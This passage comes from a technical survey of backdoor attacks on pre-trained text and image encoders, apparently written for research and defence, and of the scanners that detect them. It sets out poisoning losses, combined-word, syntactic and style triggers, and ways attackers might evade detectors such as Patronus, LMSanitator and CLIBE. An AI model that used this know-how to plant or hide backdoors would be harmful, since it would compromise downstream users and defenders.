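UOR should be easy for Patronus to find because UOR's training rewards the pattern Patronus searches for. When n + 1 vectors of equal length are as far apart as possible, every pair has a cosine of −1/n, which is about −0.17 for six triggers. Tight clusters in that arrangement would easily meet both of Patronus's similarity thresholds. The clean-text term prevents a perfect arrangement. *UOR* doesn't report the similarities, but its plots of a BERT encoder with three triggers show separate clusters.

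LMSanitator's result is harder to predict. Fifteen triggers give its search many places to converge, but by default a candidate must also change the output by a mean squared difference of more than 0.1. Triggers whose targets are made of +1s and −1s typically change it by about ten times that much. UOR's loss doesn't set a distance, so its clusters could be closer to the clean outputs.

Each of the three evasion penalties that Zhao and colleagues tried would conflict with UOR's training, because UOR's loss rewards all three properties that Patronus looks for. Two of the penalties failed with POR partly because they conflicted with its fixed target vectors. UOR learns its vectors, which removes that conflict but not the one with its loss. An attacker would have to weaken the contrastive loss itself, for example by rewarding separation only up to a limit, and nobody has published such a test.

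### Aiming at the vectors of ordinary inputs

An attacker can send triggered inputs to a region where ordinary inputs already lie, instead of giving the trigger its own region. TransTroj, an attack presented in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), does this for image encoders. The attacker picks a class, such as sunflowers, downloads ten photographs of it, and averages their vectors to get a reference vector r. BadEncoder also targets the vector of a real photograph, but TransTroj adapts the trigger to the target before changing the encoder.

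In the first stage, the attacker searches for a faint pattern t that already makes the clean encoder F place images near r:

$$\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(F(x+t),\, r)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|t\|_\infty \le 10$$

The pattern covers the whole image, and the limit means that it changes no colour value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the second stage, the attacker trains a poisoned encoder F̃ to strengthen this similarity while keeping clean images in place:

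$$\max_{\tilde F}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\tilde F(x+t),\, r)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos(\tilde F(x),\, F(x))\big]$$

with λ set to 10. The attacker needs no labels for the 50,000 images used in training.

Wang and colleagues expected the TransTroj backdoor to survive fine-tuning because the user's data contain real images of the target class. If the target is sunflowers, a classifier that still recognises them should also respond to a trigger that resembles them. Consistent with this explanation, TransTroj succeeded on between 91% and 100% of triggered images across three encoders and six tasks after 20 rounds of fine-tuning the whole model. BadEncoder nearly always works on a frozen encoder, but its success rate after the same fine-tuning was below 10% on most of the tasks. The choice of target explains only part of TransTroj's durability, because replacing its optimised trigger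 with an ordinary patch reduced the success rate on one object-recognition task from 99% to 11%.

One encoder could carry five triggers for five classes, each with a success rate of at least 98%. The attack was less reliable with one reference photograph than with ten. With one particular photo of a dog as the target, it succeeded only 6% of the time, because the finished classifier didn't recognise that photo as a dog. The attack usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, although two of the three encoders lost about 3.5 points on pet breeds. It can only produce the chosen label if the user's task includes that class, although Wang and colleagues call it task-agnostic.

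TransTroj was tested against layer resetting and pruning, but not against DECREE. The representation still collapses, since every triggered image moves towards the target r. DECREE may still miss the attack because the trigger covers the whole image, as it does in CTRL, an attack that DECREE missed. In that case, the trigger would hide the backdoor and the ordinary-looking target would contribute little.

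In text, the choice of target vector could matter more. Zhao and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between different ordinary sentences in a clean BERT. If a trigger sent every sentence to the vector of one ordinary sentence, the similarity between a sentence with and without the trigger would also average about 0.64. Patronus treats a word as a trigger only if this similarity is below 0.4, so it would miss the trigger even if all the triggered sentences had identical vectors. A higher threshold might solve this, since harmless words leave the similarity at about 0.97, but Zhao and colleagues describe stable accuracy only for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5.

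*UOR* describes an existing text attack of this kind, BadCSE (2022), which aligns triggered text with sentences that the attacker chose beforehand. According to *UOR*, the attack depends entirely on this choice and doesn't carry over to arbitrary tasks. An attacker who knows roughly what the user will classify could choose suitable sentences, but without that knowledge would lose the label coverage that widely spaced vectors provide.

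### When two triggers combine

An attacker who plants several target vectors creates others by accident. LMSanitator's long search for target vectors also returned some that the attacker had not chosen. Wei and colleagues traced one of these to a pair of triggers, "qt" and "pt". A text containing both produced an output very similar to that vector, which looked like a superposition of the two triggers' target vectors.

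A simple picture is that the encoder averages the two target vectors when a text contains both triggers. The average is +1 where both vectors have +1 and zero where they disagree. If the vectors are perpendicular, their average has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them. The average is therefore distinct from both targets, and different texts containing both triggers would still cluster there.

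Dividing a backdoor among several target vectors could make it easier for a scanner to find. Six triggers form 15 pairs, so six planted vectors could create up to 15 unplanned ones, and the scanner's search can converge on any of them. Requiring two triggers at once doesn't obviously help the attacker, because their combined output is also a single vector that the search could find. LMSanitator's soft prompt has seven embeddings, which may be enough to imitate both triggers.

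Patronus produced a similar surplus. Only about 53% of the words it flagged in backdoored encoders were planted triggers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to training with several triggers at once, because the extra words have an effect similar to the triggers' combined effect. In a separate test, Patronus flagged none of 15 clean encoders, which supports this explanation, but the sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 18%.

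Combining two triggers could still help an attacker once the system is running. LMSanitator can filter inputs by comparing the signs of the encoder's output with those of the target vectors it has found, and it flags an input when more than 80% of the signs match. If the combined output is the average of the two triggers' target vectors, it matches each vector on the half of the entries where the two agree, and on about half of the rest by chance. The match is then about 75%, so the filter could miss the pair unless the search had also found the combined vector.

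Some of Wei and colleagues' weaker results came from NeuBA on the smaller BERT, where the filter left attack success rates of 24% on news articles and 37% on Yelp reviews. They suspect a related problem, that NeuBA's backdoors already respond to some clean sentences. If so, adding a trigger to one of those sentences could produce an unfamiliar vector.

An attacker can also spread a backdoor across several target vectors, so that a single trigger sends different inputs to different vectors. If m perpendicular vectors each receive an equal share of the triggered inputs, the average cosine similarity between those inputs falls to about 1/m. The caption-based backdoors that DECREE sometimes missed may be a mild case of this. Feng and colleagues report 87.5% accuracy in the caption-based scenario, compared with 100% in 14 of the 18 scenarios they tested. An attacker who uses several vectors has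 less control, however, because an input's label may depend on which vector it receives.

### Planting the backdoor in early layers

A text encoder is a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT. Each layer turns the vectors from the layer below into new ones, and the user's classifier normally uses the last layer's output. Fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, since the early ones hold general knowledge about language that most tasks can share. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, reasoned that a backdoor would last longer in the early layers. They call such backdoors "deeper", meaning closer to the input.

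Ordinary poisoning computes the loss from the last layer's output and so changes mainly the upper layers. Li and colleagues instead applied one shared linear classifier F to every layer and added up the losses:

$$L \;=\; \sum_i \Big[\, L_{CE}\big(F(\hat h^i),\, y^*\big) + L_{CE}\big(F(h^i),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here h^i and ĥ^i are the vectors of the start marker at layer i for clean and triggered text, y is the correct label, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The published formula swaps the clean and triggered vectors, apparently by mistake. The cross-entropy loss L_CE is low when the classifier gives the intended label a high probability. Training therefore makes the first layers respond to the trigger, not only the last.

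This attack ties the trigger to a label instead of a target vector, so the attacker needs labelled data, either from the user's task or from a similar one (proxy data). POR, NeuBA and UOR require neither.

Li and colleagues measured success by adding the trigger to texts outside the attacker's chosen class and counting how many the fine-tuned model assigned to that class. SST-2 contains short film reviews, IMDB contains long ones, and Lingspam and Enron are collections of emails. RIPPLe, an attack from 2020, was also designed to survive fine-tuning.

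| Attacker's data | User's data | Clean BERT | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.9% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.6% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.7% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

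Layerwise poisoning did better than RIPPLe in seven of the eight rows, but its success depended heavily on the data. Proxy data worked nearly as well as the real task's data when the user had short reviews, but were almost useless in the last row. Text length explains some of this difference. SST-2 reviews average 10 words and IMDB reviews 230, and Li and colleagues normally inserted the trigger only once. When they inserted it ten times, the rate for the fourth row rose from 15% to 56%.

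The 38-point gap in the first row also depends on how the user fine-tunes. Fine-tuning used a learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, of 0.0001, five times the attacker's rate and twice the top of the usual range for BERT. When fine-tuning used the attacker's rate of 0.00002, all the attacks worked. RIPPLe also ran without one of its components, which edits the trigger words' embeddings directly. The figures show that layerwise poisoning resists unusually aggressive fine-tuning, but they probably overstate its advantage under ordinary conditions.

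Li and colleagues then checked where the backdoor was in a fine-tuned model. The trigger still strongly affected predictions from the early layers, but its effect faded in the top few. They also swapped the trigger for another meaningless word and compared the start marker's vectors. The swap changed these vectors little in the lower layers of models built on a clean or RIPPLe-poisoned encoder, but after layerwise poisoning it changed them from the first layers onwards.

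Other backdoors extend below the top layer without a special loss. UOR survived when the user reset BERT's last layer before fine-tuning. *UOR* suggests that the lower layers already connect the trigger to a feature, so a new top layer only changes which label the feature leads to. TransTroj stayed effective in a ResNet-18 image encoder until Wang and colleagues reset the last four of its 17 convolutional layers. The attack's success rate then fell from nearly 100% to 33%, but accuracy on clean images also fell, from 88% to 79%.

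### What a scanner could still detect

Li and colleagues designed the layerwise loss so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. They used pairs of words as triggers to defeat a search through single words, but they didn't test the attack against a scanner that examines the encoder's output. Planting a backdoor in the early layers shouldn't hide it from such a scanner. The classifier uses the last layer's output, so the trigger has to affect that layer to change the label. The attacker's loss also covers the last layer directly, so the backdoor is already active there when the user downloads the encoder. It fades in the top layers only during fine-tuning, which comes after the scan.

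To hide the backdoor from the scanner, an attacker would need the upper layers to suppress it at release and let it through after fine-tuning. The layerwise loss instead trains every layer to respond to the trigger from the start.

The lack of a target vector could make the backdoor harder for scanners to detect. The vectors of triggered reviews only have to land on the negative side of the classifier's boundary, and they may stay spread out there. Those of negative reviews are already on that side and need not move, so the average shift that LMSanitator measures could be smaller. However, training with cross-entropy often pushes vectors well past the boundary, which might produce a tight cluster anyway. The published tests of LMSanitator and Patronus don't cover this case, because they used only attacks with fixed target vectors.

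### Reading every layer

TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics), an existing detector for image classifiers, uses every layer to check individual inputs while the classifier is running. Suppose a photograph of a dog carries a trigger and the classifier labels it a truck. At each layer, TED ranks a set of clean reference images by their distance from the photograph and records the rank of the nearest truck. In the early layers, dogs and other animals are likely to be closer, so the nearest truck may rank 50th. In the last layers, it may rank first. A real photograph of a truck should have other trucks nearby in most layers. TED flags inputs whose sequence of ranks across the layers looks unusual.

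TED examines every layer but is still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that weaken the differences TED relies on. Both leave the correct label on some of the triggered training images, so the classifier responds less strongly to the trigger. Both also train with a weak or partial trigger and use the full trigger only in the attack. This makes the ranks of triggered images look more like those of clean images.

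TED-LaST makes two changes to the detector:

- **A separate detector for each class.** It compares an image labelled "truck" only with other images that receive this label. Triggered images can look normal among all classes together and still stand out among trucks, because their ranks change more from layer to layer.
- **A weight for each layer.** It links each reference image to its nearest neighbours and checks how cleanly the class separates from the others. Layers with a cleaner separation count for more.

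On CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, these changes raised the F1 score from 69% to 94% for Adap-Blend and from 79% to 93% for Adap-Patch. On traffic signs, the score for Adap-Patch rose from 60% to 98%, while TED already scored 95% for Adap-Blend. Half of the test images carried a trigger, so the scores are higher than they would be in normal use. Mo and colleagues set the detector to flag about 5% of clean inputs, so if one input in a thousand carried a trigger, about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

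Neither detector can scan a downloaded encoder, because both need a finished classifier and an input that may carry the trigger. TED-LaST also uses 200 clean examples per class. But an encoder scanner could use the same idea by calculating LMSanitator's two main measures, the shift in the output and the similarity across sentences, at every layer. Layerwise poisoning might then be easier to detect than an ordinary backdoor. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the early layers of a model built on a clean encoder hardly responded to the trigger word, so a strong response there would be suspicious.

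Testing more layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a scanner tested 12 layers separately, with a false alarm rate of 5% at each, it would wrongly flag about 46% of clean encoders if the errors were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower. TED-LaST avoids separate tests by combining the layers into one score, but it weights the layers using class information that an encoder scanner doesn't have.

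An attacker who releases a poisoned encoder controls the whole training process, while Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch change only the training images and their labels. The attacker could therefore add a penalty at every layer, much as Li and colleagues added a reward at every layer. Such a penalty might weaken the backdoor more than one on the last layer alone, because it leaves the encoder fewer places to carry the trigger's signal, but nobody has measured by how much.

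## Attack experiments with syntactic, stylistic and combined-word triggers

An attacker can also keep ordinary target vectors and change the trigger. The three text scanners all search for a short trigger to insert into ordinary sentences, so the obvious alternatives are a sentence structure, a writing style, or a pair of words that activates the backdoor only when both appear.

### Triggers without a fixed string

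A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause. To insert this trigger, an attacker might rewrite "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Another sentence with the same structure could begin with "If" and share no important words with the first. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) call such triggers dynamic because their wording changes from text to text, unlike a static trigger, which is a fixed word or phrase.

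Scanners that search for trigger words rely on some fixed string activating the backdoor in any sentence, but a dynamic trigger may have no such string. PICCOLO and a similar classifier scanner called DBS can sometimes find words that change the labels of the particular sentences used in the search. But Zeng and colleagues calculate that, with randomly chosen sentences, the chance of reaching an 80% attack success rate is below 5%. The defender would have to know the trigger already to choose suitable sentences.

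This is a bigger problem for Patronus, which has to return words, than for LMSanitator or AMDET. Those two need only embeddings that move the encoder's output to the backdoor's target, and such embeddings might activate the internal features the encoder uses to detect a sentence structure.

### Two words that are harmless alone

Combined words are the simplest way to defeat a search through the vocabulary. Li and colleagues used pairs of meaningless fragments, such as "cf" and "bb", in their layerwise poisoning attack, which plants a backdoor in an encoder's early layers. In their example, a classifier rates a film review as positive with 98% confidence. The rating stays the same when "cf" is added, but switches to negative with 99% confidence when both fragments are present.

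Ordinary poisoning with a pair wouldn't guarantee this, because the encoder might learn to respond to either word. The attacker therefore adds a third term to the loss:

$$L \;=\; \sum_i \Big[\, L_{CE}\big(F(\hat h^i),\, y^*\big) + L_{CE}\big(F(\tilde h^i),\, y\big) + L_{CE}\big(F(h^i),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here ĥ^i is the vector at layer i for text with both trigger words, h̃^i is the vector for text with only one, and h^i is the vector for clean text. As before, y* is the attacker's label, y is the correct label and F is the shared classifier. The published formula again swaps the clean and triggered vectors. The middle term trains the encoder to treat text with only one trigger word as if it were clean.

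To test this, Li and colleagues inserted each word from a dataset of film reviews on its own and measured how often it changed the label. After ordinary poisoning, the trigger word clearly stood out. After training with the extra term, the two halves of the trigger could change the label only when inserted together.

The pair was often as effective as a single word. The table shows the share of triggered texts that the fine-tuned classifier assigned to the attacker's label, with layerwise poisoning in both cases:

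| Attacker's data | User's data | Single-word trigger | Two-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 44.0% | 39.0% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 15.0% | 13.8% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Enron | Enron | 48.4% | 72.4% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 2.4% | 32.2% |

Word pairs did slightly worse on film reviews and much better on spam. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra term forces the encoder to learn a connection between the two words that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase. The main drawback was that accuracy on clean film reviews was up to two percentage points lower than with a single-word trigger.

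BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a scanner can test each one alone. The number of unordered pairs is

$$\frac{30{,}000 \times 29{,}999}{2} \;\approx\; 450 \text{ million}$$

A scanner that could test 1,000 candidates a second would need 30 seconds for single words, a little over five days for pairs, and about 140 years for sets of three. Li and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which is true as the number of words in the trigger increases. But the number of pairs is only the square of the vocabulary size, and a defender with many graphics cards could test them all, so an attacker who wants to rule out exhaustive search needs at least three words.

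### Whether gradient search avoids the arithmetic

The scanners don't test every combination of words. Patronus uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement word at once, so its computing time doesn't depend directly on the number of combinations. But the gradient helps only if part of the trigger already has some effect. If "cf" does nothing without "bb", the gradient can't guide a search that starts from two random words toward either trigger word. Li and colleagues' extra term creates this situation.

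Even then, the search would need at most about 30,000 starts, one for each possible first word, instead of trying all 450 million pairs. This assumes that the gradient points clearly to the second word once the first is in place. Patronus would also need a design change, because it inserts each candidate word into a separate copy of the text and verifies each word alone.

The closest published evidence comes from Patronus's search for long words that BERT splits into fragments, because a split word also depends on several tokens. Zhao and colleagues searched for both types of trigger with beam search, which keeps several promising combinations at each step, and with a faster greedy search, which updates each trigger separately. The ranges cover three versions of the attack:

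| Search | Single-token triggers found | Whole-word triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, two rounds | 90–95% | 58–77% |
| Beam search, three rounds | 94–97% | 71–79% |
| Beam search, five rounds | 99–100% | 77–86% |
| Greedy search, five rounds | 89–94% | 59–78% |

Zhao and colleagues report an average of 86% for whole words, but this is the best of the three five-round results, which average 82%. Recall was still rising at five rounds, so a longer search might raise it further, though five rounds already took about an hour per encoder for the two POR attacks.

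Despite the lower recall, Patronus detected every encoder with whole-word triggers, probably because it needs to find only one of an encoder's triggers. If the search found each trigger independently with a probability of 77%, it would miss all six in an encoder about once in 7,000 times. An attacker who planted only one whole-word trigger would escape detection about a quarter of the time, but could reach only one label.

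These figures probably overstate how well Patronus would do against Li and colleagues' word pairs. Patronus uses a list of 7,000 whole words, but there is no comparable list of arbitrary pairs, and those words alone form about 24 million pairs. The whole-word attacks also didn't train the encoder to treat individual fragments as harmless, so some fragments may have had a partial effect that guided the search.

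PICCOLO had a similar problem with long phrases. When Zeng and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers for film reviews, it detected 95% of backdoors with a one-word trigger but only 70% of those with a long phrase. It recovered a few words from some phrases and none from others.

LMSanitator may handle word pairs better, since its soft prompt might imitate both words at once. Its good results on POR's phrase triggers don't confirm this, because POR doesn't train the encoder to treat the separate parts of a phrase as harmless.

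### Planting sentence structures in an encoder

Most attacks with dynamic triggers poison a classifier for a known task. In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) planted such triggers in an encoder without knowing what task it would be used for. They used five sentence structures as triggers, such as a question that begins with a word like "why" or a statement that begins with a prepositional phrase.

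The attacker first builds a poisoned training set by using a paraphrasing model called SCPN to rewrite clean sentences into each of the five structures. The attacker then discards unusually awkward rewrites, as measured by perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. This leaves six groups of sentences, one clean and five rewritten.

Training then minimises the sum of three losses:

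$$L \;=\; \lambda_c L_c + \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_a L_a$$

The first loss, L_c, keeps the encoder's outputs for clean sentences close to those of a frozen copy, as in POR. The second, L_p, is a contrastive loss like the one in *UOR*, except that each group of sentences shares a structure instead of a trigger word.

The third loss, L_a, helps the encoder distinguish the structures, which is harder than noticing an unusual word because topic and style also vary from sentence to sentence. To find where BERT processes grammar, Cheng and colleagues tested each layer on tasks such as predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural when other nouns stand between it and its subject. Layers 6 to 9 of the 12 generally did best. During training, the attacker attaches two small classifiers to these layers, one to identify the structure and the other to separate rewritten sentences from clean ones.

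This third loss raised the attack success rate by 74 percentage points on long film reviews and by 45 on news articles, but by only 3 on offensive tweets.

### Success on seventeen tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on 17 tasks, including sentiment, spam, abusive language, news topics and the comparison of two sentences. These averages come from their results for each task:

| Attack | Average success rate | Tasks with at least 80% success | Average loss of clean accuracy |
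|---|---|---|---|
| SynGhost | 94% | 17 | 4.8 points |
| POR | 78% | 11 | 3.9 points |
| NeuBA | 59% | 3 | 4.0 points |

SynGhost's lowest success rate was 85%. It did especially well on long texts, because a paraphrase changes the whole text, whereas the effect of an inserted word is diluted. On one spam task it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 53% for POR.

Clean accuracy stayed about the same on spam emails and on one set of toxic comments, but fell by 15 points on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing and by 19 on a test of whether a passage answers a question. Cheng and colleagues attribute these two drops to the limited number of weights that the user trained, and report that they shrink to about 2 points and 1 point with more computing power. This is plausible, since POR lost 15 points on both tasks. Some of SynGhost's structures also occur in ordinary writing,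 so clean sentences could sometimes trigger the backdoor, which may explain part of its extra loss.

Partial training also helped the attacker in these tests, because fine-tuning started at the syntax-aware layers and left the attacker's weights unchanged in the layers below. When users fine-tuned all of BERT on two tasks, the best of the five triggers still worked every time. But measuring only the best trigger favors the attacker more than the average used in the main test does.

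The number of labels the attacker could reach depended on the task. Cheng and colleagues report a coverage score that counts the triggers that work but caps how many can count towards any one label. For Yelp reviews the score was 100%, so the five triggers reached all five star ratings. For news articles it was 60%. Since almost every trigger worked there, that score is possible only if four triggers led to one topic and the fifth to another, so the attacker could reach only two of the four topics.

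### How much of the success comes from the rewriting

Rewriting a sentence can change its predicted label even if the encoder is clean, because automatic paraphrases often lose part of the meaning and a classifier may handle unusual grammar badly. Shen, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) that the trigger isn't the main reason for the high success rates of style and syntax backdoors, and that earlier work overestimated these attacks.

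*SynGhost* contains some figures that help to measure this effect. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues first planted the backdoor using film reviews and then fine-tuned the encoder for other tasks. They also list success rates for a clean encoder, apparently on the same rewritten texts:

| Task | Clean encoder | SynGhost |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 42% | 88% |
| Yelp ratings | 34% | 99% |
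| News topics | 13% | almost 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 25% | 92% |
| Spam emails | 4% | 100% |
| Sentence similarity | 73% | 100% |

The backdoor makes a large difference on most of these tasks, especially spam and news. But on sentence similarity, rewriting alone was enough to produce most of the errors, and on short film reviews it could account for almost half of them. SynGhost's success rates are therefore best compared with the clean encoder's.

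Better paraphrases could reduce this problem. Cheng and colleagues also used a large language model to write 100 negative film reviews and then rewrite them to begin with a subordinate clause. The backdoored classifier labelled all the rewritten reviews positive. Their average perplexity was 49, compared with 48 for the originals, so they read about as fluently.

### Three defences, none of them an encoder scanner

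Fluent triggers directly counter ONION, which filters text by deleting odd words. On long film reviews, SynGhost's success rate stayed between 75% and 99% after ONION filtered the text, whereas attacks with inserted triggers lost about 70 percentage points on average. This was expected because a trigger based on sentence structure doesn't depend on any single odd word.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean text, because some of them may serve the backdoor. SynGhost kept working until the defender had removed about 35% of the neurons in tests on film reviews and about 45% in tests on offensive tweets. By the time the defender had removed half, the classifier was no longer good enough to use.

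Cheng and colleagues designed the third defence, maxEntropy, themselves. It checks inputs while the finished classifier is running. The defender makes several altered copies of an input, classifies each one, and averages the entropy of the predictions:

$$H \;=\; -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

where M is the number of labels and y_i is the probability that the classifier gives to label i. The entropy is zero when the classifier is certain. With two labels it reaches its maximum of 1 when both are equally likely.

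A classifier built on a POR encoder gave predictions with unusually high entropy for texts with a trigger. Cheng and colleagues explain that the attacker can't choose where the user's classifier will draw its boundary, so triggered texts may land close to it. They set the entropy threshold at 0.89, which corresponds to probabilities of about 69% and 31%. Filtering out texts above this threshold reduced POR's success rate on offensive tweets from 100% to 10% without affecting clean texts. With SynGhost, the entropies of clean and triggered texts overlapped, and the filter made little difference.

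Cheng and colleagues cite LMSanitator but didn't test SynGhost against it, or against any other encoder scanner.

### The clusters remain

SynGhost hides the trigger, but the encoder's representations of triggered inputs still collapse into clusters. Its contrastive loss trains the encoder to form tight, separate clusters, and plots of the poisoned encoder's outputs show one for each sentence structure. LMSanitator and Patronus look for these clusters, but they might still miss the backdoor if their searches can't produce an input that reaches one.

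The task is harder for Patronus, because adding a single word to a sentence doesn't rearrange its grammar. For LMSanitator, some evidence comes from the backdoored encoder's attention. In a triggered film review, Cheng and colleagues found that this attention was mostly on the opening word "when" and the punctuation, with little on words such as "boring". If a few tokens like these carry most of the signal, a soft prompt might be able to imitate them. But LMSanitator inserts its soft prompt at a random position, and the sentence's structure depends on where those tokens are.

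A defender could also search for sentence structures instead of strings. The same paraphrasing model could rewrite a few hundred clean sentences into many different structures, and the scanner could measure whether any structure makes the outputs cluster far from their usual positions. None of the four encoder scanners works this way. The attacker might still choose a structure that the defender didn't include.

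### Writing style as a trigger

A writing style can also serve as a trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced LISM, an attack in which a style-transfer model rewrites text in the attacker's chosen style. Pan and colleagues argue that inserted words distort a sentence's meaning and make it look abnormal, which helps defenders remove them. They tested LISM on five types of model and three tasks, using three styles, and against three possible defences.

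Style transfer can also distort the meaning. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a customer complains about paying a thousand dollars to learn that a dog's kidneys were failing. The rewritten version leaves out the price and the diagnosis, and the dog "dies of kidney troubles". Some of a style trigger's success may therefore come from the rewriting, as with sentence-structure triggers.

One version of LISM hides the backdoor in the early layers. The attacker trains these layers to separate the classes and to give triggered texts the same internal representation as clean texts from the target class. The attacker then freezes these layers and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. Triggered texts therefore don't form a separate cluster far from ordinary outputs, so a scanner that looks for such a cluster might miss them. Unlike SynGhost, this attack requires knowing the user's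 task in advance.

### Changing the weights to expose the trigger

Some detectors examine how a whole model behaves instead of reconstructing its trigger. *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks (2024)* describes TABDet, which uses the final scores a model computes for its possible answers. One TABDet detector covers sentence classification, question answering and recognizing names in text, though it does less well on names. "Task-agnostic" refers to this range of tasks, not to an attacker who doesn't know the later task. TABDet works only for inserted triggers and can't handle style transfer, a limitation that *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models (2026)* repeats.

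CLIBE, from Zeng and colleagues, is a scanner for dynamic triggers. It leaves the input text unchanged and makes small changes to the model's weights. The idea is that a backdoored classifier contains neurons that respond to the trigger and push the prediction towards the attacker's label. These neurons are inactive on clean text, but a small change to the weights may activate them. Almost any text will then receive the attacker's label, even without the trigger.

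The scan begins with ordinary text from Wikipedia. CLIBE runs it through the suspect classifier and keeps passages that the classifier labels with high confidence. It then considers every pair of labels, with one as the source and the other as the target. For each pair, it takes up to 80 passages with the source label and looks for a small weight change δ that makes the classifier give them the target label:

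$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{cls} + \lambda L_{cluster} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_{:,i}\|_2 \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every column } i$$

The classification loss L_cls falls as the target label's score rises relative to the others. The clustering loss L_cluster falls as the passages' vectors become more alike. The limit ε matters because a large enough change would make any classifier give every input the same label. CLIBE changes the attention weights in only one layer, the fourth in BERT or the fifth in RoBERTa. It also limits the change's direct effect to the first ten tokens of each passage, because the optimiser would otherwise memorise the 80 passages.

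CLIBE next applies the changed weights to passages it hasn't used. For each one, it subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the target label's score. In a backdoored classifier, these differences tend to lie close together because the same neurons dominate every prediction. CLIBE sorts the differences into narrow bins and calculates their entropy, which is low when most fall into a few bins. It flags the classifier if the entropy for any pair of labels is below 2.0. In one example with a style trigger, the entropy was 1.11 for the backdoored classifier and 2.89 for a clean one.

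Zeng and colleagues also prove that backdoored models are more sensitive to weight changes than clean ones, but only for a small two-layer network with idealised data. For BERT and RoBERTa, the evidence is experimental.

### How well CLIBE works

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on classifiers for film reviews, Yelp reviews, toxic comments and news. On average across these four tasks and both types of encoder, it detected 95% of the style backdoors and 89% of the syntax backdoors, and falsely flagged about 3% of clean classifiers. DBS detected 25% and 20% respectively, even though Zeng and colleagues tuned its threshold for the best result with at most 10% false alarms. These results support the argument that searching for fixed words is a poor way to find abstract triggers.

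CLIBE performed worse when the backdoor affected only texts from one class. It then detected 96% of the style backdoors but only 58% of the syntax backdoors, missing 20 of 48. PICCOLO detected 54% of the syntax backdoors.

In a separate test, reducing the share of poisoned training examples from 10% to 1% lowered CLIBE's detection rate on one type of backdoor from at least 90% to 80%, while the attack's average success rate fell from 97% to 85%. The change may still benefit an attacker, but each detection rate comes from only 20 classifiers, so the decline in detection is uncertain.

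Zeng and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks:

- **Scattering the confidence.** The attacker trains the classifier to give triggered texts different levels of confidence, so that the score differences spread out. CLIBE still detected more than 90% of the style backdoors, but its average for syntax backdoors fell to a little over 70%.
- **Freezing the checked layer.** The attacker leaves clean weights in the layer that CLIBE changes, and in some cases in all the later layers of the encoder too. CLIBE detected 97% of these backdoors.
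- **Hiding the backdoor below the checked layer.** This is the early-layer version of LISM. CLIBE detected all 20 classifiers, apparently because changing the fourth layer amplifies what the layers below have already computed.

The last two results suggest that an attacker can't escape detection just by moving the backdoor to a different layer. But none of the three attacks involves training the classifier directly against CLIBE's search. An attacker who did this would repeatedly look for the small weight change that CLIBE would find, then train the classifier so that the change no longer affects its output on unseen texts.

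### Why CLIBE cannot yet scan an encoder

CLIBE needs a finished classifier because its search depends on labels. Zeng and colleagues assume the user is a model hub operator scanning classifiers that other people have fine-tuned. Their conference presentation (2025) names only one limitation, which concerns text generators trained to produce a fixed sequence of words. For someone who has downloaded an encoder, the lack of labels is a more immediate obstacle.

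One solution would be to train a small classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier. A similar approach failed for image encoders when the classifier's data didn't include the attacker's target class. Scanning a classifier might work better against SynGhost, whose triggers reached at least one label in all 17 tasks. A scan takes six to seven minutes for a classifier with two labels and about 13 minutes for one with four, so a defender would have time to try several tasks.

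CLIBE's clustering loss doesn't use labels, so it might also work on the encoder directly. The scanner would look for a small weight change that brings the vectors of a few sentences together, then check whether the same change moves the vectors of other sentences to the same place. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this version. It would still depend on the vectors of triggered inputs gathering at one point.

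## Attack experiments that spread out triggered image representations

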